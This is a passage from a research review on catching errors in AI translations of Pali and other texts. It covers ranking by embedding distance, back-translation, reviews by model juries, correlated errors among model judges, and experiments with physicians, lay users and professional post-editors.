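In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) first tested whether unusual translations are wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each translated 1,700 passages. For each passage, the researchers used the average embedding of three published human translations as the centre. They then divided the distance of each model's translation from the centre by the average distance of the human translations. A result of 1 means that the model's translation is about as far from the centre as a typical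 human translation, and 2 means twice as far.

Of the 6,800 translations, 1,203 had a relative distance above 1.5. Three other models judged these, with the Pali and the human translations in front of them but without knowing which model had written the translation. The majority decided whether it was valid or had a minor or major error. The last column of this table, calculated from the researchers' figures for each model, leaves out Grok 4.3:

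| Relative distance | Translations | With a major error | With a major error, without Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.0 | 726 | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| 2.0–3.0 | 353 | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| Above 3.0 | 124 | 51.6% | 7.1% |

The steep rise comes almost entirely from Grok, which produced 61 of the 64 major errors in the most distant group. Its most common major error was leaving text out. Among the other three models, the most distant translations were wrong about as often as the moderately distant ones, although only 42 of their translations were in the most distant group. Distance therefore seems useful for detecting a model that drops whole lines, but much less useful for detecting subtler mistakes.

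Many distant translations were good. One had a relative distance of 4.67 because it was unusually terse and used "beg" where the human translators had monks seeking alms. A translation with a relative distance of only 2.48 wrongly had the daughters of Māra, the Buddhist tempter, promise to tie up their father. In the Pali, they promise to capture the Buddha and bring him under their father's control.

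One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 300 translations to check the panel. Of the 15 errors the researcher labelled major, the panel rated 10 as major and five as minor. Among 200 translations with a relative distance below 1.5, the researcher found three major errors. If that 1.5% rate held for all 5,597 translations in this range, they would contain about 84 major errors, half as many as the panel found in the distant ones. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three errors.

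### Ranking translations without a human version

Someone translating a new text has no human translations to check the result against. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, compared warning signs of errors available in that situation. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 each translated 15,493 passages, giving 46,479 translations. Metzger chose capable models below the top tier so that there would be enough errors to find.

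One warning sign, measured from the Pali alone, was an unusual passage, meaning one with rare words, few stock phrases and few close parallels elsewhere in the canon. Another was how much a translation differed from those of the other two models. For back-translation, GPT-5.5 translated the English back into Pali, and the result was compared with the original using chrF, a metric that counts shared letter sequences.

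GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saw the Pali and the English and scored the translation from 0 to 100. Metzger averaged the three scores. These reviewers are generally considered stronger models than the translators, so a second panel, made up of the two translators that had not written the translation and Kimi K2.6, tested whether that mattered.

Metzger then needed to find out which translations were wrong but could not have all 46,479 judged, so Metzger ranked them by a preliminary risk score that combined how unusual the Pali was with two measures of distance. The sample consisted of the 500 riskiest translations and 500 from each of five less risky groups. The three stronger models judged these 3,000 translations, this time with a human translation to help them, and by majority vote found major errors in 207 (6.9%). Because the sample overrepresented risky translations,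 the estimated rate for all the translations was lower, at 2.9%.

The table shows the share of major errors a reviewer would catch by checking the 20% of translations that each method rates riskiest. Metzger ran the back-translations and reviews only on the sample, so those methods have no estimate for the full set.

| Ranking by | Caught in the sample | Caught in all translations (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
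| Review by three stronger models | 94.7% | – |
| Review by three comparable models | 79.2% | – |
| Unusual Pali plus distance from other models | 71.0% | 60.6% |
| Back-translation | 67.1% | – |
| Unusual Pali alone | – | 48.7% |
| Distance from other models alone | – | 40.9% |
| Distance between the Pali and the English | – | 36.5% |
| Random choice | 20% | 20% |

Review by a stronger model was clearly the best method. Choosing passages by how far their translations differed from other models' translations caught twice as many errors as choosing at random, but choosing passages just for being unusual, before they were translated, worked better.

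Of the 600 translations that back-translation ranked as riskiest, 23.2% had a major error. Only 207 translations had a major error in total, so even a perfect ranking would have reached 34.5%. The stronger reviewers reached 32.7%.

Back-translation added little to the two simpler signs, unusual Pali and distance, because it mostly found the same errors. It caught 139 errors and the other two signs combined caught 147, but 128 of these were the same. Ranking by all three signs raised the share caught from 71.0% to 72.5%. The comparison may be slightly unfair to back-translation, since the sample was selected with a preliminary score that filled it with items extreme in unusual Pali and distance, which made those signs look better. The test also used a crude form of back-translation, in which a correct Pali synonym counted as a loss and nobody read the results.

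### Checking the reviewers against a person

The three stronger models had also produced the labels, so their 94.7% partly measures how well they agreed with themselves. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 of the translations by hand and found 91 major errors. The 10% that the stronger reviewers rated riskiest contained 47.3% of these errors, compared with 81.6% of the errors in the larger sample.

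Most of that drop occurs because 50 translations, ten per cent of the 500, can contain at most 55% of the 91 major errors. The reviewers' top 50 included 43 major errors, close to the maximum of 50. Their top 100 included 67, or 73.6% of the total.

A fairer comparison is how often a randomly chosen translation with a major error ranks as riskier than one without. Guessing would give 50%. For the stronger reviewers, the figure was 97% with the models' labels and 92% with Metzger's. For the comparable models, it was 88.5% and 79%. The stronger panel led with Metzger's labels too, so its lead isn't only due to being scored against the models' own labels. Metzger had picked the 500 partly by these same scores, so the exact figures could differ in ordinary use.

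Metzger acknowledges that anyone who already translates with the best available model has no stronger model to review the translation, and expects these users to get the weaker of the two panels' results.

The average of the three reviewers' scores ranked a major error as more suspect than another translation 97% of the time, compared with 81% for the spread between their highest and lowest scores. A passage that all three score low is usually wrong, but reviewers can disagree about a passage because it is open to interpretation.

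### What a ranking is good for

Suppose an editor has time to check 20% of the 46,479 translations, or about 9,300. At the estimated error rate, choosing them at random would find about 270 major errors. Choosing them by how unusual the Pali is and how much the translation differs from those of other models would find about 830, roughly three times as many.

About 540 major errors would remain in the translations nobody checked. The error rate in those translations would be about 1.4%, half the original, so roughly one passage in 70 would still mislead its readers.

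A ranking also doesn't show how many translations need checking. An editor who reviews the riskiest 20% does so whether the book is flawless or full of mistakes, and still doesn't know how safe the rest is. In Metzger's sample, the preliminary score separated the 500 riskiest translations from the rest but barely distinguished among the others. Major errors occurred in 28% of the riskiest 500, 1.4% of the middle fifth of the ranking and 1.8% of the lowest-risk fifth.

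A fixed cut-off gives a clearer warning. When at least one of the three stronger reviewers gave a translation 60 points or less, it had a major error 80% of the time. But this rule caught only 53% of the major errors, so a translation that passed could still easily have one. Before using either method to approve translations, someone would have to measure how many errors remain in the approved ones, using human labels for similar texts.

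### Juries of models

In Metzger's study, three reviewers' scores went into one average. Whether this is better than using the best reviewer alone depends on the task. Jawade and Wolfe (2026), in *TQLite*, tested such a jury on WMT's 2022 data, which covers three language pairs. Three OpenAI models marked errors, a formula turned the marks into scores, and the researchers averaged them. The figures show how often each evaluator agreed with the human annotators about which translation system, or which translation of a segment, was better:

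| Evaluator | Ranking systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1% | 56.4% |
| o3 | 92.3% | 56.1% |
| o4-mini | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| o4-mini, three times | 88.0% | 56.3% |
| All three models | 89.8% | 57.1% |

On single segments, the jury did slightly better than its best member. Averaging three runs of o4-mini gave much of the same gain, so part of the benefit came from smoothing out random variation rather than from the models' different knowledge. The jury did worse than o3 alone at ranking systems because it also counted the judgments of weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not on the jury, scored 57.1% on segments by itself. Using one better model would therefore have been as useful as combining three, and probably cheaper.

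A paper in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* (2026) tested a jury on whether a translation was publishable, a question closer to sign-off. The researchers defined publishable as having no major or critical errors. They weighted the members' votes using logistic regression, a statistical method that learns each weight from examples with known answers. It can give less weight to a member that merely repeats another. Across three subject areas and nine language pairs, the jury matched or beat its best member in nearly every condition.

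The researchers conclude that companies could decide publishability automatically. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of a checker's F1 scores for publishable and unpublishable translations. The jury scored higher than its members, but macro-F1 doesn't measure how many of the translations it approves contain a major error. A company would also need examples that people had already judged, and training on a client's own kind of text substantially affected how many cases the jury caught.

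Models can also discuss a translation instead of voting on it. In the same volume, Shen, Naradowsky and colleagues tested several forms of debate between models translating from English to Japanese. The best form improved on a single model's first attempt, but most of the gain came early. In later rounds the models often put errors back in because they kept revising translations that were already good, so it helps to keep the earlier versions.

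Juries and comparisons both work better if the models differ. In another paper in the European Association for Machine Translation's volume, Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove compared human translations of English news, literature and poetry into Dutch with translations by four models. A program could clearly separate the human translations from the models', and the models' translations tended to resemble each other. If models share a style, two similar translations are weaker evidence that both are right.

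### Round trips as a benchmark

Back-translation has worked better for ranking models than for checking single texts. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) introduces a test called Lost in Translation, built from 200 short English texts, including research abstracts and slang. A model translates each text through four languages in turn, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and then back into English. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the result with the original and deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it keeps at least 80 of its 100 points.

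There are eight such chains. On the three that used only well-resourced languages, Gemini 3 Flash passed 97% of the time. On the two that included languages with little training data, such as Hausa and Guarani, it passed 59% of the time, the next-best model passed 32%, and 14 of the 22 models tested passed 3% or less. A chain's pass rate makes each translation look weaker than it is, because the text must survive every step. If each of the five steps had an independent 90% chance of preserving the text well enough, only 59% of texts would survive all five.

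To see whether round trips reflect what users experience, the researchers tested six versions of open models on simple trips from English into one language and back. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their ratings in the same seven languages on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. With six models, this means the two rankings differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and LMArena users rate chatbot answers in general rather than translation accuracy.

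Skorobogat and colleagues also tried idioms, ambiguous words and other material that could undermine a round-trip test. The models ranked in much the same order as before, which the researchers take as evidence that the method is robust. But both tests relied on round trips, so neither would have detected an error that disappeared when the text was translated back.

A pass also does not mean that a text is correct, since a text with four major errors still passes, with exactly 80 points. When a text fails, the score does not show which of the five translations went wrong. Oksanen summarises earlier research that found the same limit. Round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences.

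Back-translation can still beat direct review if the reviewing model is weak. In his own test, Oksanen used EuroLLM-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a desktop machine, to check farm manuals with planted errors in 24 languages. These are the shares it detected, leaving out one type of error that needed a different scoring method:

| Method | Before training on the manuals | After training |
|---|---|---|
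| Back-translation | 87% | 67% |
| Direct comparison of the two texts | 22% | 90% |

Before training, the model could translate sentences reasonably well but could not judge translations. Training enabled the reviewer to judge them, but it also made the back-translator less likely to reveal errors. In the worst case, where "must" had been weakened to "should", the back-translator revealed the error 94% of the time before training and 30% afterwards.

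The figures for back-translation overstate how well it would work in practice, because the scoring program knew which error to look for in each sentence. A tired reader comparing two English manuals would miss some errors. Still, the test helps explain why review was so clearly better in the Pali study, where the reviewers were among the strongest models available and could already do what EuroLLM had to learn.

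### How often models make the same mistakes

All these methods depend on how correlated the errors are, which researchers have measured mostly on tasks other than translation. Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. The ten judges in their main group were five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges by the formula for the effective number of judges.

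They also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges, and they were all wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Choosing models from different companies did not help much, since leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's models did with each other. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

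Yet the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time on RewardBench. Judges that share most of their errors can still be very accurate if they make few. The vote was only about one point better than the average judge, so almost all of its accuracy came from the individual models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a harder benchmark, the vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge. Adding eight other models raised the vote's accuracy to 71.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF but lowered it to 91.5% on RewardBench.

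Shared errors are common on exam questions too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of this overlap, because accurate models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

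The same researchers used one model's answers to grade the others. This overrated weaker models, because the grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and underrated stronger ones, because it sometimes rejected their correct answers. A model reviewing translations could make both mistakes.

Models can make the same mistake even when one of them is confident in its answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared chatbot-style judges with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, on grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about 50% expected if the judges erred independently. Letting Jev decide the cases it was sure of and passing the rest to another judge raised accuracy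 by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

### Shared errors in translation itself

None of the translation studies discussed here reports a correlation between models' errors, though Metzger and colleagues come closest. Their panel found major errors in 150 passages. Only one of the four models had made a major error in 132 of these passages, two had in 17, and three had in one. Major errors were therefore usually confined to one model's translation of a passage, which is encouraging for anyone who compares translations.

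The overlap is still larger than chance would produce. Two models failed on the same passage in 20 cases, counting the passage with three failures as three pairs. Independent errors at the same rates would have produced about four such cases. Because errors were so rare, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1. The estimate is rough because the panel had judged fewer than half of the models' translations of these passages and did not record whether two models made the same mistake.

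Metzger's counts allow a similar estimate for the checkers, based on the 207 major errors in the sample:

| Pair of checks | Missed by one | Missed by the other | Missed by both | Missed by both if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger and comparable reviewers, top 10% | 38 | 80 | 33 | 15 | 0.47 |
| Back-translation and unusual Pali plus distance, top 20% | 68 | 60 | 49 | 20 | 0.66 |

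These checks' misses were much more strongly correlated than the translators' errors. With a correlation of 0.66, two checks are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The figures come from one language and a sample with many risky items, and they leave out errors that the labelling models missed.

If most major errors appear in only one model's translation, the other models' translations should usually contain the information needed to catch them. Yet flagging translations by their embedding distance from the others caught only 41% of the errors in Metzger's full set. The two studies used mostly different models, but a likely reason for the low rate is that an embedding compresses a whole passage into one list of numbers, which a missing "not" may change less than a difference in style does. A strong model that read the translations side by side might notice the missing "not", but neither Pali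 study tried this.

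## Experiments with users who cannot read the translation

Several research groups have given checks on AI translation to people who do not know the other language and recorded their decisions. A doctor who is warned about a translation still has to decide whether to give that translation to the patient. If doctors misread the check, it is no use to them, however many errors it finds. A weaker check may help if it shows them something they can judge for themselves.

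### Deciding without help

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors read Spanish messages, with English translations, from a fictional woman who had lost something in the museum, and picked which of two photographs showed the place she described. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a photograph of a floor. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested the other photograph, of a wall of sticky notes.

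Visitors who knew no Spanish did not notice any kind of error, even when the English was odd, as in "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase." Those who knew some Spanish noticed odd English but not changes in meaning. Both groups chose the wrong photograph more often when the translation was misleading, and they were about as confident as when it was correct. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on bad translations because they had no way to judge them, not because they believed them. The visitors also had little choice, since they had to pick a photograph and could not ask a Spanish speaker. Only 63 of them knew no Spanish, so the study could have missed a weak ability to spot errors.

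These visitors could at least read the translation. People who can read only the original often rely on back-translation, as Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025) note in *Translation in the Hands of Many*.

### Back-translation and confidence

*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 52 English speakers had to send requests through web forms, for example to a hotel, in Czech or Estonian, which they didn't know. They could reword the English as often as they liked and watch the translation change. The software sometimes showed them a back-translation, sometimes highlighted English words that might cause trouble, and sometimes suggested paraphrases. After each request, the participants rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5, and native speakers later rated its quality on the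 same scale.

Back-translation raised participants' confidence by about 0.6 points but did not significantly improve the translations. Rewording the source text improved some translations and made others worse. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", which was translated into Czech as teaching an Englishman, and corrected the error by changing "English" to "English language". Another replaced "has expired" with "is out of date" and got a worse translation.

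The extra confidence may have been justified, because the translations scored 4.2 out of 5 on average, which also left little room for improvement. But confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14), so participants who felt sure of a translation were hardly more likely to have a good one.

### Physicians and discharge instructions

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They saw 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. They decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty-five physicians saw a back-translation, also by Google. The other 30 saw a quality estimation program's verdict that the translation was consistent with the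 source, retained most of its meaning, or preserved only some of it.

The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. A right decision counts as plus the physician's confidence, a wrong one as minus, and the score is the average:

Score = average of (±confidence / 5)

The published scores appear to be percentages. Quality estimation raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation moved it only from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be chance. On the dangerous mistranslations, however, back-translation was much better. These are some of the sentences that Mehandru and colleagues report, with the risk that bilingual physicians assigned to each translation:

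| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy and three drugs for it | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

The program's ratings explain much of the gap. It rated both high-risk translations as retaining most of the meaning, and it put only two of the nine translations with at least moderate risk in the lowest category. A physician who trusted these ratings would have handed over most of the nine. Quality estimation did better overall because it helped physicians accept good translations, whereas back-translation probably made some of them look wrong.

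Physicians afterwards rated how confident they would be using their aid at work. The ratings were 2.6 out of 5 for quality estimation and 1.6 for back-translation, although quality estimation let more of the dangerous errors through.

### Four aids compared

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested a wider choice of aids on 73 people in the United States who spoke English and little or no Spanish. They left out one person who had failed both attention checks. The participants imagined that a Spanish-speaking neighbour needed official guidance on COVID-19. For each of 20 sentences they saw the English and a Spanish translation, and decided whether it was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it. Then they saw an aid and decided again. Each participant had one of four aids throughout:

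- error highlights, with which a quality estimation program coloured suspect words in the Spanish
- a short explanation in English of how good the translation was, written by the language model Llama 3 70B
- a back-translation by Google Translate
- a question-and-answer table

The table is meant to make a back-translation easier to check. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes how to build such a table. A language model breaks the English sentence into single facts, and a second program removes any that contradict the sentence. A model then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Answers that differ suggest an error.

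In an invented example, the original is "Take one tablet twice a day with food", and the Spanish says "twice a month":

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should you take at a time? | One | One |
| How often should you take them? | Twice a day | Twice a month |
| What should you take them with? | Food | Food |

In the experiment, the table showed matching answers in orange and different ones in blue. An error does not show up in the table if the back-translation undoes it or if no question covers it.

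The results, as shares of correct decisions, were:

| Aid | All, before | All, after | Good translations, after | Bad translations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Model explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Back-translation and the tables each raised accuracy by about 11 points, nearly twice as much as the explanations did. The improvement with highlights was small enough to be due to chance. People with the tables were the most accurate at the end, but also at the start. The difference between them and the back-translation group was not statistically significant.

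No group decided a second time without an aid, so some of each improvement could come from thinking again. The 5-point rise in accuracy with highlights gives a rough estimate of that effect, because the highlights provided little useful information.

### Wrong changes of mind

Participants who saw explanations, back-translations or tables corrected almost the same number of wrong decisions: 69, 68 and 68 out of 360, respectively. But those who saw explanations changed a right decision to a wrong one 48 times, compared with 26 times for back-translations and 28 for tables. Participants who saw highlights corrected 52 wrong decisions and changed 36 right ones to wrong ones.

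The explanations mainly made people more suspicious. On bad translations, the explanations led to 45 right changes and 17 wrong ones. On good translations, people wrongly withdrew approval 31 times and rightly gave it only 24 times. A participant who reads that a Spanish phrase is inaccurate cannot check the claim, but anyone who reads English can see that "twice a month" is not "twice a day". Participants still found the explanations as helpful as the back-translations and tables, giving all three an average of 4.39 out of 5, so asking users which aid they like is a poor way to choose one.

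A stronger model, such as one of the reviewers in Metzger's Pali study, would probably write more accurate explanations. People who believed those explanations would be wrong less often, but they still could not tell when the model had made a mistake.

Participants recognised good translations more easily than bad ones. Before they saw any aid, they made the right decision on 73% of the good translations but only 51% of the bad ones. Even with the tables, they would have shared nearly a third of the bad translations with the neighbour. Some of those errors may not have been clear-cut, because on average one in five of the five bilingual people consulted would also have shared a bad translation. All five had agreed about the good ones.

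### Why the experiments disagree

Back-translation improved decisions in Ki and colleagues' experiment, made no clear difference to the physicians' overall score, and did not improve the Czech and Estonian texts. One reason for the different results is that Zouhar and colleagues' participants had to find better wording after noticing a problem, which is harder than deciding not to share a translation.

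The studies also differed in where the errors came from. For both directions, Mehandru and colleagues used Google Translate and Zouhar and colleagues used models with the same design, so the second translation could repeat or undo a mistake in the first. Ki and colleagues started from correct human translations and had GPT-4o add errors, for example by changing or deleting a phrase. Google Translate had not made these errors and had no particular tendency to reverse them, so they were more likely to show up in the English back-translation. Ki and colleagues also used public guidance translated into Spanish, which is probably easier to translate back than hospital notes in Chinese.

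Planted errors may make the question-and-answer tables in particular look more effective than they are. Ki and colleagues tested the tables automatically by measuring how many words the two sets of answers shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. With planted errors, the overlap was 0.82 for a harmless spelling mistake and 0.50 for a changed meaning. The difference was much smaller with errors that translation systems had made in biomedical texts, where the overlap was 0.69 for critical errors and 0.74 for translations with no error that mattered. Even in that last group, only 43% of the answers matched exactly, so a reader would have to dismiss many differences in wording. The method still did better than the alternatives in a simulation of whether to accept each translation, with 76% of decisions correct, compared with 69% for an automatic comparison of the original and the back-translation.

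Oksanen points out that these experiments all used general translation systems to translate back, whereas the system that hid errors in his farm manuals had been trained on the documents it was checking.

Quality estimation also helped the physicians but not the people who shared COVID-19 guidance. The physicians read a verdict in plain English, while the other group saw coloured marks on Spanish words they could not read and found this the most tiring of the four aids.

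### Experiments from 2026

Back-translations and tables both assume that users can tell whether two texts in their own language mean the same thing. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, tested this assumption with 306 English speakers. ChatGPT-4 wrote an easy-to-read paraphrase of each English text, and a researcher revised it into a second version that restored much of the lost content. Each participant saw an original text next to one of the two versions, which was presented as the result of translating the text into Chinese and back, and rated the quality of the translation from 1 to 7.

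For simple stories, the more faithful version scored 0.58 points higher. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was 0.02 points, although the faithful version shared about three times as much vocabulary with the original. A single quality rating cannot show whether readers missed the lost content or noticed the loss and preferred the easier text. The comparison is also limited because the groups that saw the two versions took part at different times. Still, someone who back-translates a contract or a consent form may not notice a lost condition, even with both texts in English.

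*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 45 people listened to French recordings and read English machine translations of them. Participants could replace any sentence with a professional translation, but they lost points for each replacement. A program then answered a question about the passage. Participants earned points if the answer was right and lost points if an error they had left in made it wrong.

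People with intermediate or fluent French got better at this over 16 passages, but those with only basic French did not and tended to ask for more and more replacements. Highlighting suspected errors raised the share of correct answers from 65% to 70%, but lowered the average final score from 46.9 to 38.5 points because people replaced too many highlighted sentences. Showing a written transcript of the French raised the score to 49.8. These differences are uncertain because each group had only 15 people, four or five of whom had basic French. The highlights may also have been unrealistically good, because the program that produced them had a correct English version of each recording.

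In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) used a human reader instead of a back-translation. They had 174 people record requests in English, such as a question for a pharmacist. None of them knew Portuguese. One of four systems translated each request into Portuguese, and a Portuguese speaker answered up to ten questions about the translation. The English speakers rated the translation from 1 to 5 for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use it. They rated it again after learning how many questions the Portuguese speaker had answered correctly and how a bilingual person had scored the translation.

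| Speakers | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| Native speakers of Hindi | 3.76 | 3.35 |

The ratings also became more varied as people learned which translations had worked. The Hindi speakers' ratings fell most, probably because they had received worse translations, which they could not have known at first. Attanasio and colleagues found that the share of correct answers predicted the final ratings much better than standard automatic metrics did, partly because the speakers had just seen the answers. But a real reader sees the translation itself, so a back-translator cannot hide its errors. Anyone with a willing recipient can do something similar by asking that person, through an interpreter or a separate translation, what the message told them to do.

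None of these three experiments used the strongest models of 2026. Better models should make fewer errors and write more reliable explanations, but they would not make the *Meditations* easier to compare.

### When errors are rare and time is short

Researchers need to include enough bad translations to measure how often people catch them. Half of the translations in Ki and colleagues' study were bad, as were 13 of the 28 that physicians saw in Mehandru and colleagues' study. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately chose sentences that were likely to be mistranslated. They cite an earlier audit that found potentially harmful errors in only 8% of Google's translations into Chinese and 2% of those into Spanish.

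If only 50 of 1,000 translations were bad, and people with question-and-answer tables performed as they did in the experiment, they would share about 16 bad translations and 806 good ones, and send 34 bad and 144 good ones to a bilingual reviewer. About 2% of what they shared would be bad, compared with 27% in the experiment, but four out of five reviews would be of good translations. Before seeing the tables, the same people would have shared about 23 bad translations and requested about 240 reviews, so the tables would reduce both errors and reviewers' work.

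That calculation assumes people stay as careful when errors are rare. A nurse who has seen 50 tables in a row with nothing wrong may stop reading them, or start to ignore blue answers because the last ten reflected only differences in wording. None of these experiments ran long enough, with few enough errors, to show whether this happens.

The conditions were also easier than in a busy hospital. Ki and colleagues' participants had nothing else to do, and they earned a bonus if more than 70% of their decisions were correct. The physicians were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to ignore lawsuits and regulations. Participants in both experiments lost nothing by refusing a translation. In a hospital at night, refusing one may mean keeping a patient waiting for hours until an interpreter is free, so some doctors who would refuse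 a doubtful translation in a survey might give it to the patient.

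## Experiments with professional translators as reviewers

In those experiments, people who doubted a translation could usually refuse it or send it to someone bilingual. A bilingual reviewer can compare the translation with the source but may still overlook errors. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting errors in a machine translation, having professionals edit it, and counting how many of the planted errors are corrected.

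### How much a reviewer catches unaided

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, planted 13 serious errors in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. The errors included a removed negation, two swapped numbers and several altered acronyms. Professional translators who edited the texts without hints corrected 44% of these errors. In a smaller follow-up, *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) had eight professionals edit 200-word Dutch translations, each containing two planted errors. Without hints, they corrected 62.5% of the errors.

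Reviewers seem to miss natural errors about as often. Sarti and colleagues had 12 other translators mark the errors in 148 segments before and after editing. Editing without hints reduced major errors from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch, a drop of a little over half in total.

Knowledge of the subject can matter as much as knowledge of the language. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups edit French machine translations of 24 research abstracts about language technology. Four people from the translation field, who could be translators, linguists, students or teachers, left 131 errors uncorrected, or 37%. Researchers who worked on language technology left 68, or 19%. Many of the researchers also had the advantage of editing abstracts of their own papers, so they knew what they had meant to write.

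Editing can also make a correct translation wrong. In Minder and colleagues' study, the subject experts introduced 33 errors and the translation group 26. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026), 20 students edited ChatGPT's Spanish translation of a short German news item about inflation. In 21% of the 132 errors and changes that the researchers recorded, a student had replaced correct wording with an error. These students had only intermediate German, so professionals would probably do this less often.

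### Highlighting suspected errors

If reviewers miss errors because their attention slips, a program that highlights suspicious words might help. Sarti and colleagues tested this with 42 professional translators, half of them for each language. Six produced a set of human-made highlights, 24 edited the texts, and 12 judged the results. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Each editor worked under one of four conditions:

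- no highlights
- human-made highlights, on words that at least two of three other translators had changed in the same text
- highlights from XCOMET, a quality estimation program that had learned from errors marked by people
- highlights where the translation model was uncertain, measured by how much its token probabilities varied when the researchers repeatedly switched off random parts of it

Each condition had three editors per language, whom the researchers had assigned so that fast and slow editors were evenly spread.

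No kind of highlighting made editors consistently faster. The researchers compared each editor's speed with and without highlights on similar texts. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the editors were slower with highlights, by a factor of up to two. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster, by a factor of up to three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that editors stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, while a clumsy phrase in a post is quick to fix.

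The highlights also affected editing differently in each language. Italian editors changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. Dutch editors changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with highlights, and they concentrated their changes on the highlighted words.

Highlights could prompt editors to change words whether or not they are wrong. To test this, the researchers looked at what editors without highlights had done to the same words. These editors were 1.8 to 6 times as likely to change a word that was highlighted for others as one that was not, compared with about 1.2 times for words chosen at random. The highlights therefore tended to mark real problems.

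The table shows what happened to the planted errors, and how many major errors remained in the 148 segments after editing, on average per editor:

| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Human-made | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| XCOMET | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

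Editors with any of the three kinds of highlights corrected more of the planted errors, and human-made highlights were only slightly better than automatic ones. But editors with highlights did not consistently leave fewer major errors in the text. Over both languages, editors without highlights left 43, compared with 38 for those with human-made highlights and about 60 for each automatic kind. Editors with uncertainty-based highlights had the worst result in Italian and the best in Dutch. With three editors in each group, this suggests that the figures mostly reflect differences between individual editors.

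The same doubt applies to the planted errors. One was a wrong acronym. No translator without highlights corrected it, but more than half of those with human-made highlights did, although it was not highlighted for them. Either they were more careful editors, or other highlights nearby made them read the segment more closely.

### Why accurate hints go unused

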